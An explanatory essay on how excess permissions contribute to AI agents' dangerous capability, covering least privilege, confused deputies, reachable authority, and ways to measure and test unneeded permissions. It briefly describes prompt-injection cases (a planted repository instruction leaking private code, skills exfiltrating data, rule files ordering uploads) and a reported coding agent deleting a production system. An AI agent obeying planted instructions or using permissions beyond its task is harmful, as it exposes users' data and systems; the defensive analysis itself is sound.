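# How Much of an AI Agent's Dangerous Capability Comes from Excess Permissions

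## Agents, permissions and the question of where capability comes from

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools, running commands or using accounts. For example, an agent whose only job is to write a weekly sales report needs to read a few tables in the company's database. If the engineer setting it up gives it the database administrator's password because that password is available and works, the agent can also delete those tables, read every other table, create new accounts and change what existing accounts may do.

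Suppose an AI agent with a database administrator's password deletes a company's customer records one night. The model contributed to the harm by writing a valid deletion command when nobody wanted one. The password contributed too, because the database would have rejected the same command from a read-only account. An old-fashioned reporting script could have held the administrator's password for ten years without deleting anything, because a script runs only the queries its programmer wrote. The harm required both a model and a credential, and it is hard to say how much to attribute to each. The answer affects what the company can do about it. If most of the danger comes from the password, the company can remove that danger by issuing one with narrower permissions, whichever model it uses. But if most of it comes from the model, it will remain even when the agent has only the access its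 job requires.

### What an agent holds

A permission is a system rule that lets an account or program perform a kind of operation on a kind of resource, such as reading the orders table. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a set of permissions. People usually give an agent a credential rather than a single permission, so the agent gets the whole set. Any part of that set the task does not need is excess permission, also called overprivilege in the research literature.

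*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code in repositories. A user connects a coding assistant with one of GitHub's older, broader access tokens. The token gives the assistant some 40 tools across all of the user's repositories, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs only two tools, both read-only. The paper cites a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token restricted to reading the one repository would have stopped this. But the user's next request, to fix a failing build, needs write access, and the one after that may need a different repository, so it is easy to see why people choose the broad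 token.

The tools in this example come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface standard. The server typically holds the credential, so the agent can do only what the server's tools and that credential allow. MCP servers for databases show the reporting agent's problem most clearly. A skill, by contrast, is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads and follows with the permissions of its session. In the opening example, a skill for formatting sales reports would run with full administrator permissions.

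One common precaution is a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. A sandbox is less effective if the agent can trigger processes outside it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a development agent in a sandboxed container that can trigger the company's automated build-and-release pipeline. The pipeline runs outside the sandbox with production credentials, so the agent can change production systems it has no direct access to.

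Permissions also affect dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as carrying out a cyberattack. The tester has to decide which tools and accounts the model gets. A tester who gave the reporting agent a read-only account would never see it delete a table, and would learn very little about what it might do with the administrator's password.

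### Least privilege and two ways of losing it

The standard advice on permissions is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer privileged programs to interfere with one another, and fewer to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. They offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely, not proof that it has failed.

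Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that systems should refuse access by default, helps explain why violations last. They reasoned that mistakenly refusing access is noticed quickly, while mistakenly allowing it may go unnoticed in normal use. The same goes for credentials. If the reporting agent's account were too narrow, the weekly report would fail and somebody would fix the account, but an account that is too broad produces the report every week with no sign of a problem. Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that a list of an account's current permissions can understate what its holder could end up doing, because some permissions let the holder change permissions (the problem of reachable authority).

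For agents, current formulations tie the principle to the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for an agent's access to match its current task and change with it, with explicit authorisation for anything more, so that the agent does not simply inherit broad permissions assigned at deployment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides this into separate checks, and an agent can pass one and fail another. For the reporting agent, the checks would cover which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool it has picked, which table the query may name, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what any sub-agent may do on its behalf.

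Much of an agent's excess permission comes from what computer scientists call ambient authority, the permissions a program holds just by running in a particular session. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, defines it as authority that its user exercises but does not select, and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for the right person. On a Unix computer, for example, a program asks to open a file without choosing a credential to present, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose session it is. An agent in a cloud environment acquires access the same way, without anyone needing to decide that it should. Goel's examples include keys stored in the environment's settings, network access to internal services and the right to execute commands.

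Ambient authority makes possible the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its own permissions. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. The staff gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's licence, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

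Hardy looked for a faulty line of code and found none. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

Excess permissions were part of the problem here. The compiler needed to write one file but had a licence for a whole directory. A licence for the statistics file alone would have protected the billing records but, as Hardy pointed out, not the statistics file itself. A user could still have named that file for the debugging output, and the compiler needed permission to write there. Only a system that made the compiler select its authority for each file would have prevented that. So even perfectly applied least privilege does not prevent harm done through permissions the task requires.

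An agent can act as the deputy in at least two ways. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up using the access it has for administrative work. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a second way, in which an attacker plants the instruction in material the agent reads, as in the GitHub attack.

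### Abilities, affordances, permissions and deployment context

Separating the danger that comes from the model from the danger that comes from the credential requires distinct terms for each. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, provides usable ones. It covers loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer manage, direct or stop an AI system, and it distinguishes factors intrinsic to the system from external ones.

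| Factor | What it covers | In the reporting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (intrinsic) | What the system can do under ideal conditions, with enough resources | Writing correct database commands, destructive ones included |
| Propensity (intrinsic) | What the system tends to do in real use | How often it issues a command nobody wanted |
| Affordance (extrinsic) | Resources and opportunities for acting that its surroundings offer | A network connection to the database and a tool that sends queries |
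| Permission (extrinsic) | What it may do through those affordances | Everything an administrator may do |
| Deployment context (extrinsic) | The intended use together with the environment | Sales reports, in a company whose records sit in that database |

Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse, and Stix and colleagues use the example of a social media site to distinguish them. An agent may be able to reach the site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. Deployment context matters because the same system carries different risks when it transcribes archive documents for an army than when it works inside a targeting system.

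Stix and colleagues recommend acting on the extrinsic factors mainly because researchers do not agree on which capabilities lead to loss of control, or at what level. That seems a sound reason for a policymaker who must decide now, but it is not evidence that the extrinsic factors contribute more. The definition of permission also needs to be tighter before anyone can measure with it. For measurement, a permission has to be something the surrounding system enforces. Stix and colleagues speak of what a system is authorised to do, so a line in the prompt that forbids deletions could count as withholding authorisation even though the database would still carry them out.

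*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an earlier Apollo work by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), distinguishes three kinds of capability according to the affordances they depend on. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do with its current affordances. Reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do after using its current affordances to get more. A model in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but not the contextual capability. If a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, addition is among its reachable capabilities because it can find a calculator online.

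Sharkey and colleagues conclude that more affordances enlarge contextual and reachable capabilities but leave absolute capabilities unchanged. If permissions work the same way, this partly answers the question about the reporting agent. The administrator's password lets the model use its existing ability to delete data on this particular system. It enables only actions the model could already produce, which is why the same password is much less dangerous when the script has it. Because the password's contribution depends on the model that holds it, we cannot expect the agent's dangerous capability to be a simple sum of the two contributions.

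An agent's ability also depends on more than the model itself. Sharkey and colleagues count the prompts and reference material around a model as part of the system, and note that a model with no ability in cyber offence may show some once its prompt includes documentation for attack software. By that reasoning, loading a skill can make an agent more capable without changing its permissions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, likewise treat an agent's ability as the combined result of its model, training, interfaces, memory and deployment. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of permissions therefore has to hold all of these factors fixed, including the prompts and reference material, rather than just use the same model.

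Companies already argue about this in public. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times had reported that one of Amazon's own coding tools caused a 13-hour outage in its cloud division. The tools reportedly had operator-level permissions and could make changes without review. Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI, that the interruption affected a single service in one region, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. Both accounts can be true. A narrower role would probably have prevented the outage, which supports Amazon. But the agent's contribution is the difference between how often it would cause such an outage and how often another tool or a person with the same role would, and Amazon's reply doesn't address that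 difference.

### Why the excess might matter more for agents

People and programs held permissions they did not need long before agents did. A recurring hypothesis in the recent literature is that the same excess permissions are more dangerous when an agent holds them.

Parkinson and colleagues observe that excess authority has persisted because its holders rarely use it. A script cannot use it, and an employee is busy with work and somewhat afraid of an audit. An agent chooses its actions as it works, and may try whatever its session allows when the obvious route fails. It also reads text from strangers, which might steer it. On this view, unused permissions were fairly safe because of who held them, and they lose that safety when an agent holds them instead.

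The way agents get their access may make the problem worse. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies gave people every permission their role might need because fitting access to each task was infeasible, and then did the same with agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds a reason specific to agents, which is that developers grant them broad access at the start because their value comes from their flexibility. The excess also grows over time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, describes agents that carried access granted for one purpose into later activities. In one case, an agent took an engineer's place in an approval process, and a rule requiring a second person was satisfied by someone who was no longer making the decision. CISA (2026), the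 US cybersecurity agency, together with partner agencies at home and in four allied countries, lists privilege escalation, the gaining of further permissions, among the risks that agents' autonomy and interconnectedness introduce.

There are also reasons to doubt that excess permissions matter more for agents than for people. Noyan points out that an agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software could choose the permissions for each task, which was never practical for employees. Excess may therefore be easier to remove from agents than from anyone else. Developers can also train a model to stay within its task. Goel concludes that many of the risks come from over-privileged tools rather than from new vulnerabilities. This shows that excess matters for agents, but not that it matters more for them than for a careless administrator.

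The hypothesis needs testing, and it makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that agents use permissions they do not need more often than the people and programs that held them before. The second is that more harm follows when they do. The first would be supported if, in tasks where reading was enough, agents used the administrator's powers more often than employees or scripts with the same account. The second would be supported if removing the excess permissions without changing the model reduced harm, and reduced it more than it does for the earlier holders. If agents leave their spare permissions unused as often as most employees do, or if most of the damage comes through permissions the task required, as with Hardy's statistics file, then the hypothesis is wrong or at least much too strong.

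## Defining excess permissions and testing what a task needs

Measuring whether agents use their excess permissions more often than employees or scripts do requires first defining which permissions are excess. The granted permissions, G, are everything the system would let the agent do. The used permissions, U, are the permissions in G that the agent used during a stated observation period. The needed permissions, N, are a set that is sufficient for the task but would not be if any permission were removed. The excess permissions are those in G but not in N.

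G should cover every identity the agent acts under. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a user can delegate authority to an agent, or the company can issue it to the agent's own account. If an agent has both kinds of authority, counting only one understates G.

### Unused permissions and unneeded ones

These sets define two shares. Vertical bars around a set mean the number of its members, and G∖U means the members of G that are not in U.

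- Unused share: |G∖U| / |G|
- Unneeded share: |G∖N| / |G|

The unused share is much easier to obtain, because systems log what accounts do but not what they need to do, but it is a poor substitute. Suppose the reporting agent's administrator account has 20 permissions. In March the agent reads the orders, customers and products tables every week, and it once reads the salaries table, which has nothing to do with the report. Each January the agent also needs an archive table, which it never opens in March, to compare the past year with the one before. So U covers orders, customers, products and salaries, while N covers orders, customers, products and the archive. Both shares are 16 out of 20, or 80%, yet an engineer who removed every permission unused in March would break the January report and leave the agent able to read salaries.

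As long as the account has everything the task needs, |G∖U| exceeds |G∖N| by |N∖U| − |U∖N|, which is the number of permissions the task needs but the agent did not use, minus the number it used without needing them. These two errors offset each other. In the example they cancel completely, so a match between the two shares is no evidence that the log accurately shows which permissions the task needs.

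How much a log misses depends partly on how long it runs. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) examines 16 months of activity by 38 people at a software company that let them do nearly anything in its Amazon cloud account. The average active user performed about 66 distinct kinds of action in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the whole period. Only 17 people were active in the first month, so these averages cover different groups. Still, a policy based on one month's log would probably have blocked a good deal of later work.

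Sanders and Yue dealt with this by writing a policy from one stretch of the log, the observation period, and scoring it on the next, the operation period. A permission counts as over-privilege if the policy grants it but nobody uses it in the operation period, and as under-privilege if somebody tries to use it but the policy denies it. This is a fairer test than using a single window, but it still measures use rather than need. If the reporting agent read the salaries table again in April, that permission would be scored as correctly granted.

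They left out accounts that belong to programs, because programs behaved so consistently that anyone could derive a good policy directly from the log. An agent probably falls somewhere between a program and a person, since its task may repeat every week but it chooses its steps afresh each time. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) works out which permissions small cloud programs need by analysing their source code rather than a log, because a log misses any code that did not run. An agent has no equivalent source code that lists its future steps.

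The opposite error, using a permission the task doesn't need, is easy to find among skills. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work", which tracks a user's periods of concentrated work and charts them. When the user asks for the last seven days, the agent only has to read local records and present the result. The skill also instructs it to send the report to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect network settings and traces of past commands for transmission. The log would record every permission involved as used, so the unused share would not count any of them as excess.

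Wu and colleagues call an action over-privileged if it is unnecessary, meaning the agent can complete the user's request without it, or if the request doesn't authorise it. Checking these separately is useful because a permission can be necessary without being legitimate. If the sales report had to include commissions, and commissions depended on salaries, the agent would need the salaries table even if the person asking had no right to see it. N records only what the task needs, so somebody still has to decide whether the task should go ahead.

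### Fixing the task and the unit

N depends on the task, so the same permission can be excess for one task and necessary for another. Another skill in Wu and colleagues' paper analyses code repositories and can also collect details of the user's machine and send a report to a configured address. One user asks for exactly that, but another asks only for a local summary of risky changes, which doesn't require collecting those details or sending a report. An account that serves many tasks must have at least all the permissions those tasks need, and Parkinson and colleagues note that such a set will often exceed what any particular task requires. Anyone measuring excess permissions in a standing account should therefore state whether they are comparing G with the needs of one task or of everything the account is for.

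A task's needs can also grow as the agent works. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, gives the case of an agent investigating a fault in a live system. At first it seems to need only the ticket that reported the fault, but it then has to follow the ticket to a code repository and run code to reproduce the bug. Even so, the definition of the task has to come from outside the agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) identifies the danger in letting N follow the agent's current plan. An attacker who has altered the agent's state has altered its plan too, so a system that grants whatever the plan requires would let the attacker choose the agent's permissions.

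The unneeded share also depends on how permissions are counted. With 20 separate permissions, one for each table or administrative power, the reporting agent's unneeded share is 80%. If the database offered just four (read, write, create accounts, change permissions), the agent would need one of them and the share would be 75%, though it could do the same things. Someone could even count the administrator's password as a single permission and report an unneeded share of zero, because the agent can't produce its report without the password. A share therefore means little unless its author states the unit, and even then comparisons between systems that divide up permissions differently are unreliable.

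### Permissions that lead to more permissions

G describes what the agent may do now, and some of those operations would give it further permissions. To find its reachable authority, start with G, add everything a holder of G could obtain by using it, and repeat with the enlarged set until a round adds nothing new. In symbols:

- R₀ = G
- Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ gain(Rᵢ)

Here gain(R) is the set of permissions that a holder of R can obtain in one step. The process must stop because the number of permissions is finite, and the set it stops at, R(G), is the closure of G.

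In *TAC*, Hu, Khurshid and their co-authors (2023) worked out how permissions can spread in Amazon's cloud. They reviewed more than 14,000 operations and extracted 219 templates, each of which names a kind of source, a kind of recipient and the operations that let permissions pass from one to the other. The templates fall into five categories: an account can ask the system to grant it permissions, get another component to make that request, join a group or role that already has them, run code under another identity, or create or reset another identity's credentials. Their tool draws users, groups, roles and services as a graph and passes permissions along its edges until nothing changes. It then looks for permissions that would let their holder create new edges.

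Their running example models the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. An attacker controlled a server whose role had no direct access to the data but had permission to assume a second role that could read the stored files. On a list of the server's own permissions, the dangerous one would have looked merely administrative.

For the reporting agent, the closure can matter far more than the share of unneeded permissions. Suppose an engineer cuts the account from 20 permissions to five: the four the agent needs and one that lets it change what accounts may do. The unneeded share falls from 80% to 20%, but the closure still contains all 20 permissions because the agent can restore the ones the engineer removed.

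Needed permissions also have a closure, R(N). Goel's sandboxed development agent could reach production through the company's release pipeline. If its task includes triggering that pipeline, production access lies in R(N), and removing excess permissions will not remove that access. Better permissions could remove only the part of an agent's reach in R(G)∖R(N).

A computed closure misses any route that depends on a step not on its list. Hu and Khurshid's templates cover Amazon's access-management system, so they would not reveal a password that somebody had left in a text file. In the most general models of access control, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an account could ever obtain a given permission, but the calculation is fast for systems with suitably restricted rules. The closure also includes every route the rules permit, even those that a particular AI model may fail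 to find.

### Weighting by severity

A plain count of permissions treats reading an uploaded file the same as reading the company database. A severity weight fixes this by making dangerous permissions count for more. Noyan uses 15 permissions for office agents, each in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Weight | Permissions | Total weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 4 | 12 | Reading the database |
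| Middle | 2 | 8 | 16 | Exporting a file |
| Bottom | 1 | 3 | 3 | Reading an uploaded file |
| All | | 15 | 31 | |

A task might need to read the database, export a file and use one other middle-tier permission. If the agent has all 15 permissions, it doesn't need 12 of them, or 80%. The needed permissions weigh 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so the excess weighs 24 out of 31, or 77%. Weighting lowers the figure because this task needs permissions that are more dangerous than average. The unweighted share is 80% for any task that needs three permissions, but the weighted share would be 28 out of 31, or 90%, if all three were bottom-tier, and 22 out of 31, or 71%, if all three were top-tier.

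Noyan's main measure of over-granting, the severity-weighted delta, is the weight of the permissions in G but outside N, averaged over tasks. A related measure, attack-surface elimination, is the weight that a control removes, divided by 31. Removing needed permissions also raises this score, so a control that removed everything would score 100%. Noyan therefore reads it together with the share of tasks that lose a permission they need. Noyan's own system scored 84.4%, and 23% of tasks lost a permission they needed.

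The weights are a judgement, and the result can depend heavily on them. Under weights of 3, 2 and 1, an unneeded permission to read the database counts for as much as all three bottom-tier permissions together, and arguably it should count for more. If the weights are 100, 10 and 1 instead, the weighted excess for a task that needs two middle-tier permissions and one bottom-tier permission rises from 84% to 96%. Anyone who reports a weighted share should also report the weights and the plain counts.

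Rating severity also seems to be harder than deciding what a task needs. For the original dataset, Noyan had a language model label each task's data as low, medium or high in sensitivity. A human reviewer agreed with only 60% of the labels, and Noyan dropped the labels from the scoring.

Another weakness of adding up weights is that some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can read the database and send requests to outside websites can leak the data. No fixed weight for either permission captures this, and Noyan forbids such pairs with separate rules.

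All these figures depend on someone's list of what each task needs. Noyan's dataset has 600 invented requests from the staff of a fictional company. A language model labelled each with its minimum permissions, typically two to four of the 15, so for an agent with all 15, between 73% and 87% would usually be unnecessary. One expert then labelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched on about 97% of the individual decisions but differed on at least one permission in 20 of the 60 tasks. The expert reviewed those 20 and judged their own labels wrong in ten, the model's wrong in eight, and two ambiguous. Because the expert was reviewing their own labels, these figures are probably a little too favourable.

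### Tasks with more than one minimal grant

A task may also have several minimal sets, so people can disagree about N without either being wrong. In Noyan's fictional company, customer records are in both the sales system and the data warehouse, so an agent could answer many questions about a customer with permission to read either. Noyan set a policy that the agent should use the warehouse.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens in real catalogues of permissions. In the paper's definitions, each permission s allows a set of operations M(s). A grant F is a set of permissions, and its authority footprint A(F) is the union of M(s) for every s in F. If T is the set of operations in the task, F is sufficient when T ⊆ A(F). One grant is smaller than another when its footprint is a proper subset of the other's, and a sufficient grant is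 minimal when no other sufficient grant is smaller.

The administrator's password counts as one permission that the agent cannot lose, but it is not minimal because a read-only account also suffices and has a smaller footprint. N should be minimal in the stronger sense that no narrower permission could replace anything in it.

A task may have two minimal grants that each allow something the other does not, so neither is smaller. Mathematicians call a set of such grants an antichain. The task has a single minimum only when its antichain has one member. Xu looked for antichains in the tables Microsoft and Google publish to show which permissions authorise which operations. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 mail, files and accounts.

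| Source of the tasks | Tasks | No unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, for a user's work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, for a user's personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods of one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of 2, 3 or 5 methods | 8,340 of each size | 3.4–4.0% |

Xu attributes Google's much lower rate to finer-grained permissions. The tasks are derived from the structure of the tables, for instance by grouping operations on the same kind of resource, so the rates describe the catalogues, not the work agents actually do. The 33.3% figure is based on only 24 tasks.

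One of the Google cases involves BigQuery, the company's data warehouse service. To read a project's metadata, an agent can use either of two minimal grants. The BigQuery permission allows 286 methods across 10 services, while a read-only permission for the whole cloud platform allows 565 methods across 27 services. However, 144 of the BigQuery permission's methods change something, compared with 61 of the platform permission's. (Xu classifies methods mostly by the type of web request, which may be why a read-only permission has any.) A company worried about leaks might prefer the BigQuery permission, and one worried about damage might prefer the read-only platform permission.

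Both grants have zero excess in the sense that Google offers nothing smaller that would do the job, but both also allow hundreds of methods that the task does not call. An engineer can avoid some excess by choosing better, but the vendor's catalogue imposes the rest, which can be large. For example, two minimal grants each let an agent edit a message in Microsoft Teams, but one allows 6 operations and the other allows 265. In principle, a vendor could always remove the need to choose between two such grants by offering a permission that covers only the operations they share, since these include everything the task needs.

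### Why one scale is not enough

Evaluations of agents often avoid the problem by putting every permission on a single scale and calling the grant with the lowest level the smallest. When neither of two grants is smaller than the other, the scale's designer must still either give them the same level or rank them. If they get the same level, the results don't show the choice between them. If they are ranked, the designer has chosen the order, and readers can't tell that from the score.

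Microsoft assigns almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. In the two modes with enough data, Xu found that 67.4% and 74.4% of the permission pairs that have no order share a level. Two minimal permissions for listing and creating records of what apps may access are both level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which programs call operations) and the other reaches 11. Google publishes no such levels, so Xu applied versions of a five-step ladder modelled on the one in FORTIS, a benchmark for over-privilege. These versions gave the same level to between 90.7% and 98.7% of Google's unordered pairs.

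Much of this is due to coarseness. Microsoft's scale also ties about 61% of the pairs that do have a correct order, and when Xu counted each distinct pair once, the difference between the two kinds of pair nearly disappeared. But a finer scale would not solve the problem, because reasonable measures conflict. Xu scored grants by how many operations they allow, how many of those change something, how many services they reach and whether they include administrative functions. At least two of these measures put the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of Google's unordered pairs, and for 15.7% and 23.4% in the two main Graph modes.

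Xu recommends reporting whether the agent chose a minimal grant, along with all four measures for the grant it chose. That seems right, especially because six models Xu tested chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time but the narrowest one available only 74.1% of the time.

All of Xu's figures hold the task's operations fixed. An agent can often reach the same goal through different operations, which is another reason N can have several values. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that one plan may need access to sensitive local data while another sends information to an outside service, and that neither is better under every policy. It suggests presenting the adequate plans as a set, with the access each requires. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* defines need as a family of sufficient permission sets. If a set belongs to the family, so does any set that contains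 it, since extra permission never rules out a plan. The family may have no smallest member.

The unneeded share, |G∖N| / |G|, can have more than one value when different minimal sets of permissions are each enough for the task. Suppose an agent has 10 permissions and can do its task with either of two minimal sets, one of two permissions and one of four. The unneeded share is 80% with the first set and 60% with the second, so a report should give both figures or specify which set the figure is based on.

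### Testing need by removing permissions

One can test whether a task needs a permission by removing it and checking whether the agent can still complete the task, rather than relying on someone's judgement. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for repository rules, the files in a code project that tell a coding agent about the project's conventions. An attacker who can edit such a file can also use it to make the agent do other things.

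In the running example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function without changing what it does. A rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside machine before finishing.

1. A language model translates the rule file into separate permission declarations. The upload instruction yields three: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the outside machine.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that allows all three, along with a fixed baseline that includes editing the source code. Functional tests check whether the resulting program has the new function name and still gives the right answers.
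3. Aletheia removes one declaration and builds a new sandbox from the rest.
4. It compares the operations that the two sandboxes allow, to confirm that access really fell.
5. It restores the project to its original state, and the agent does the same task in the restricted sandbox, with the same rule file, model settings and budget.
6. The same functional tests check the new result. If both runs pass and access fell, the permission was unnecessary for this task, and Aletheia flags the rule file as suspicious.

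Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each declaration, always starting from the full set. With n declarations this takes n + 1 runs. If C is the full configuration, C₋ₚ the one without permission p, and A(C) the set of operations that C allows, the criterion is:

Unnecessary(p) ⇔ Pass(C) and Pass(C₋ₚ) and A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C)

The check in step 4 matters because permissions overlap. If the agent may also read the whole directory that contains the archive, removing the separate permission for the archive has no effect, and a successful run would not show whether the task needs the archive. Reachable authority creates the same problem, because an agent that has lost access to the salaries table but can still change its own permissions can restore that access. For accounts like the reporting agent's, the comparison should therefore use closures.

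The rule file, including the upload instruction, stays the same in both runs. Wu and colleagues instead test a skill by removing or neutralising the action itself and replaying the skill, which shows whether the task needs the action. Shi and colleagues' test is closer to the question about permissions because it changes what the agent may do but not what it reads. The functional tests must also be independent of the rule file, because otherwise an attacker could define success to include the upload.

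Shi and colleagues tested the method on 314 rule files containing attacks and 85 benign ones. It flagged all 314 files with attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of the benign files (3.5%). On the benign files, the whole process took an average of 44 seconds and cost about $0.22 per file.

These numbers are impressive, but the test was narrow. Every file was tested on the same small task, renaming one function, with one model (GPT-5.5) and at most eight turns per run. The attacks asked for things unrelated to that task, so the agent could finish without them. The test would also flag a harmless instruction to publish each release on a website, because renaming a function does not require publishing anything. Shi and colleagues accept this and say that a flag indicates a request beyond what the tested task needs, not malice. The low rate of false alarms may therefore not hold for rule files that ask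 for more. Accounts with many permissions would also take more runs to test, because each permission adds one.

### What the removal test can miss

The test can mislead when two permissions can substitute for each other. Shi and colleagues give the example of two editing tools, either of which can rename the function. If only one is removed, the agent uses the other, so each looks unnecessary, but the task may fail if both are removed.

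Suppose an agent has four permissions: read the code, editor A, editor B and network access. The task requires reading the code and using one editor. If permissions are removed one at a time, the task fails only when the agent can't read the code, so the other three permissions (75%) look unnecessary. But the task needs two permissions, so the true unneeded share is 50%. In general, this test counts a permission as needed only if it belongs to every minimal set within G. The result is correct when there is one minimal set, but overstates the excess when there are several.

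The fix is to leave a permission out after each successful removal and continue from the reduced set. With four permissions this still takes five runs, and if the runs are reliable, no more permissions can be removed from the final set. The order of removal affects which permissions remain. If editor A is removed first, editor B stays. It therefore makes sense to try removing the most dangerous permissions first, so that the harmless alternatives remain. Aletheia tests each removal independently, because that is enough for its purpose of flagging suspicious requests one at a time.

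Neither procedure shows whether a narrower permission could replace a broad one. If the tester removes the reporting agent's only database credential, the report fails, so the credential looks necessary even if it grants more access than the report needs. To find that excess, the tester has to split the credential into individual operations or swap in a narrower one, then run the task again.

One successful run without a permission shows that the task can be done without it, provided the functional tests are sound. A failed run shows very little, because agents vary from run to run and the agent may have picked a bad plan, run out of turns or failed for other reasons unrelated to the permission. Shi and colleagues do not treat a failed run as proof that the task needs the permission.

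When an agent fails without a permission, the run is worth repeating, because the failure may be due to chance. If the agent would succeed half the time without the permission, seven failures in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If it would succeed nine times out of ten, three in a row would happen once in a thousand. The run with full permissions is also worth repeating, because every comparison depends on it. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time with full permissions, a single full run will fail 10% of the time, and then the test cannot flag anything.

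Some permissions make success more likely without being strictly necessary. An agent might finish 90% of its reports with access to an extra table and 80% without it. Whether it needs the table then depends on how much reliability the company wants, which the definition of N does not specify. Detecting this difference takes about 200 runs in each condition, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of finding a real effect. A tester with a small budget can expect to find the permissions a task plainly requires, but to be unsure about those that merely help.

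The functional tests also have to cover rare tasks. A removal test that runs only the reporting agent's March report would show that access to the archive table is unnecessary, which is correct for March. But the January report uses that table, so the tester has to include it to find out what the account needs over a year.

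## Unused permissions in mobile apps and browser extensions

Unused permissions are easier to find in phone apps and browser extensions than in agents. The code for an app or extension is written before a user installs it, so a researcher can look for unused permissions by reading the code, without observing what the software does. The method has four steps.

1. List the permissions that the app declares. Each app for Android, Google's operating system for phones, does this in a file called the manifest, and browser extensions have a similar file.
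2. Find every place where the code calls the system's application programming interface (API), the set of functions through which apps reach the camera, the network, the user's contacts and so on.
3. Look up each call in a permission map, a table showing which permissions the system checks when an app makes that call.
4. Subtract the permissions found in step 3 from the declared ones, and flag the rest as unused.

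If D is the set of declared permissions and C is the set that the app's calls could require, this procedure flags D∖C. For example, a video diary app might declare permissions to use the camera, the internet and the user's contacts. Its code opens the camera and plays clips from a website but never reads contacts, so one of the three declared permissions is unused.

C differs from the used permissions, U, because it covers everything the code could do, including anything a log would miss. The declared permissions, D, can also differ from the granted permissions, G, because the system may refuse a permission that an app declares. In practice, most problems have come from the map.

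### Mapping Android's permission checks

Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, built a tool called Stowaway to measure unused permissions in apps. At the time, Android showed users an app's permissions when they installed it, and they had to accept them all or cancel. Android 2.2, the version they studied, defined 134 permissions, but nobody had a full list of which function calls needed which permissions. The checks were scattered through the system's code, and the documentation gave requirements for only 78 functions. Six of those entries did not match what the system did. One of the six named a permission that does not exist, and five of the 900 apps in the main analysis requested it.

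They therefore worked out the map by experiment. They modified Android to log every permission check and then tried to call everything in the API.

They began with Randoop, an automatic test generator that calls methods more or less at random and feeds the results of successful calls into later ones. It covered 60% of the API's 16,732 methods. Randoop missed methods that needed inputs it could not produce or had to be called in a particular order, so the researchers wrote a second generator whose tests a person could edit. Together the two covered 85% of the methods, where a method counts as covered if it ran without an error. Finally, the researchers applied the removal test to single calls instead of whole tasks, running the tests for permission-protected methods with and without the permissions. If a call failed without a permission and succeeded with it, the map entry was right.

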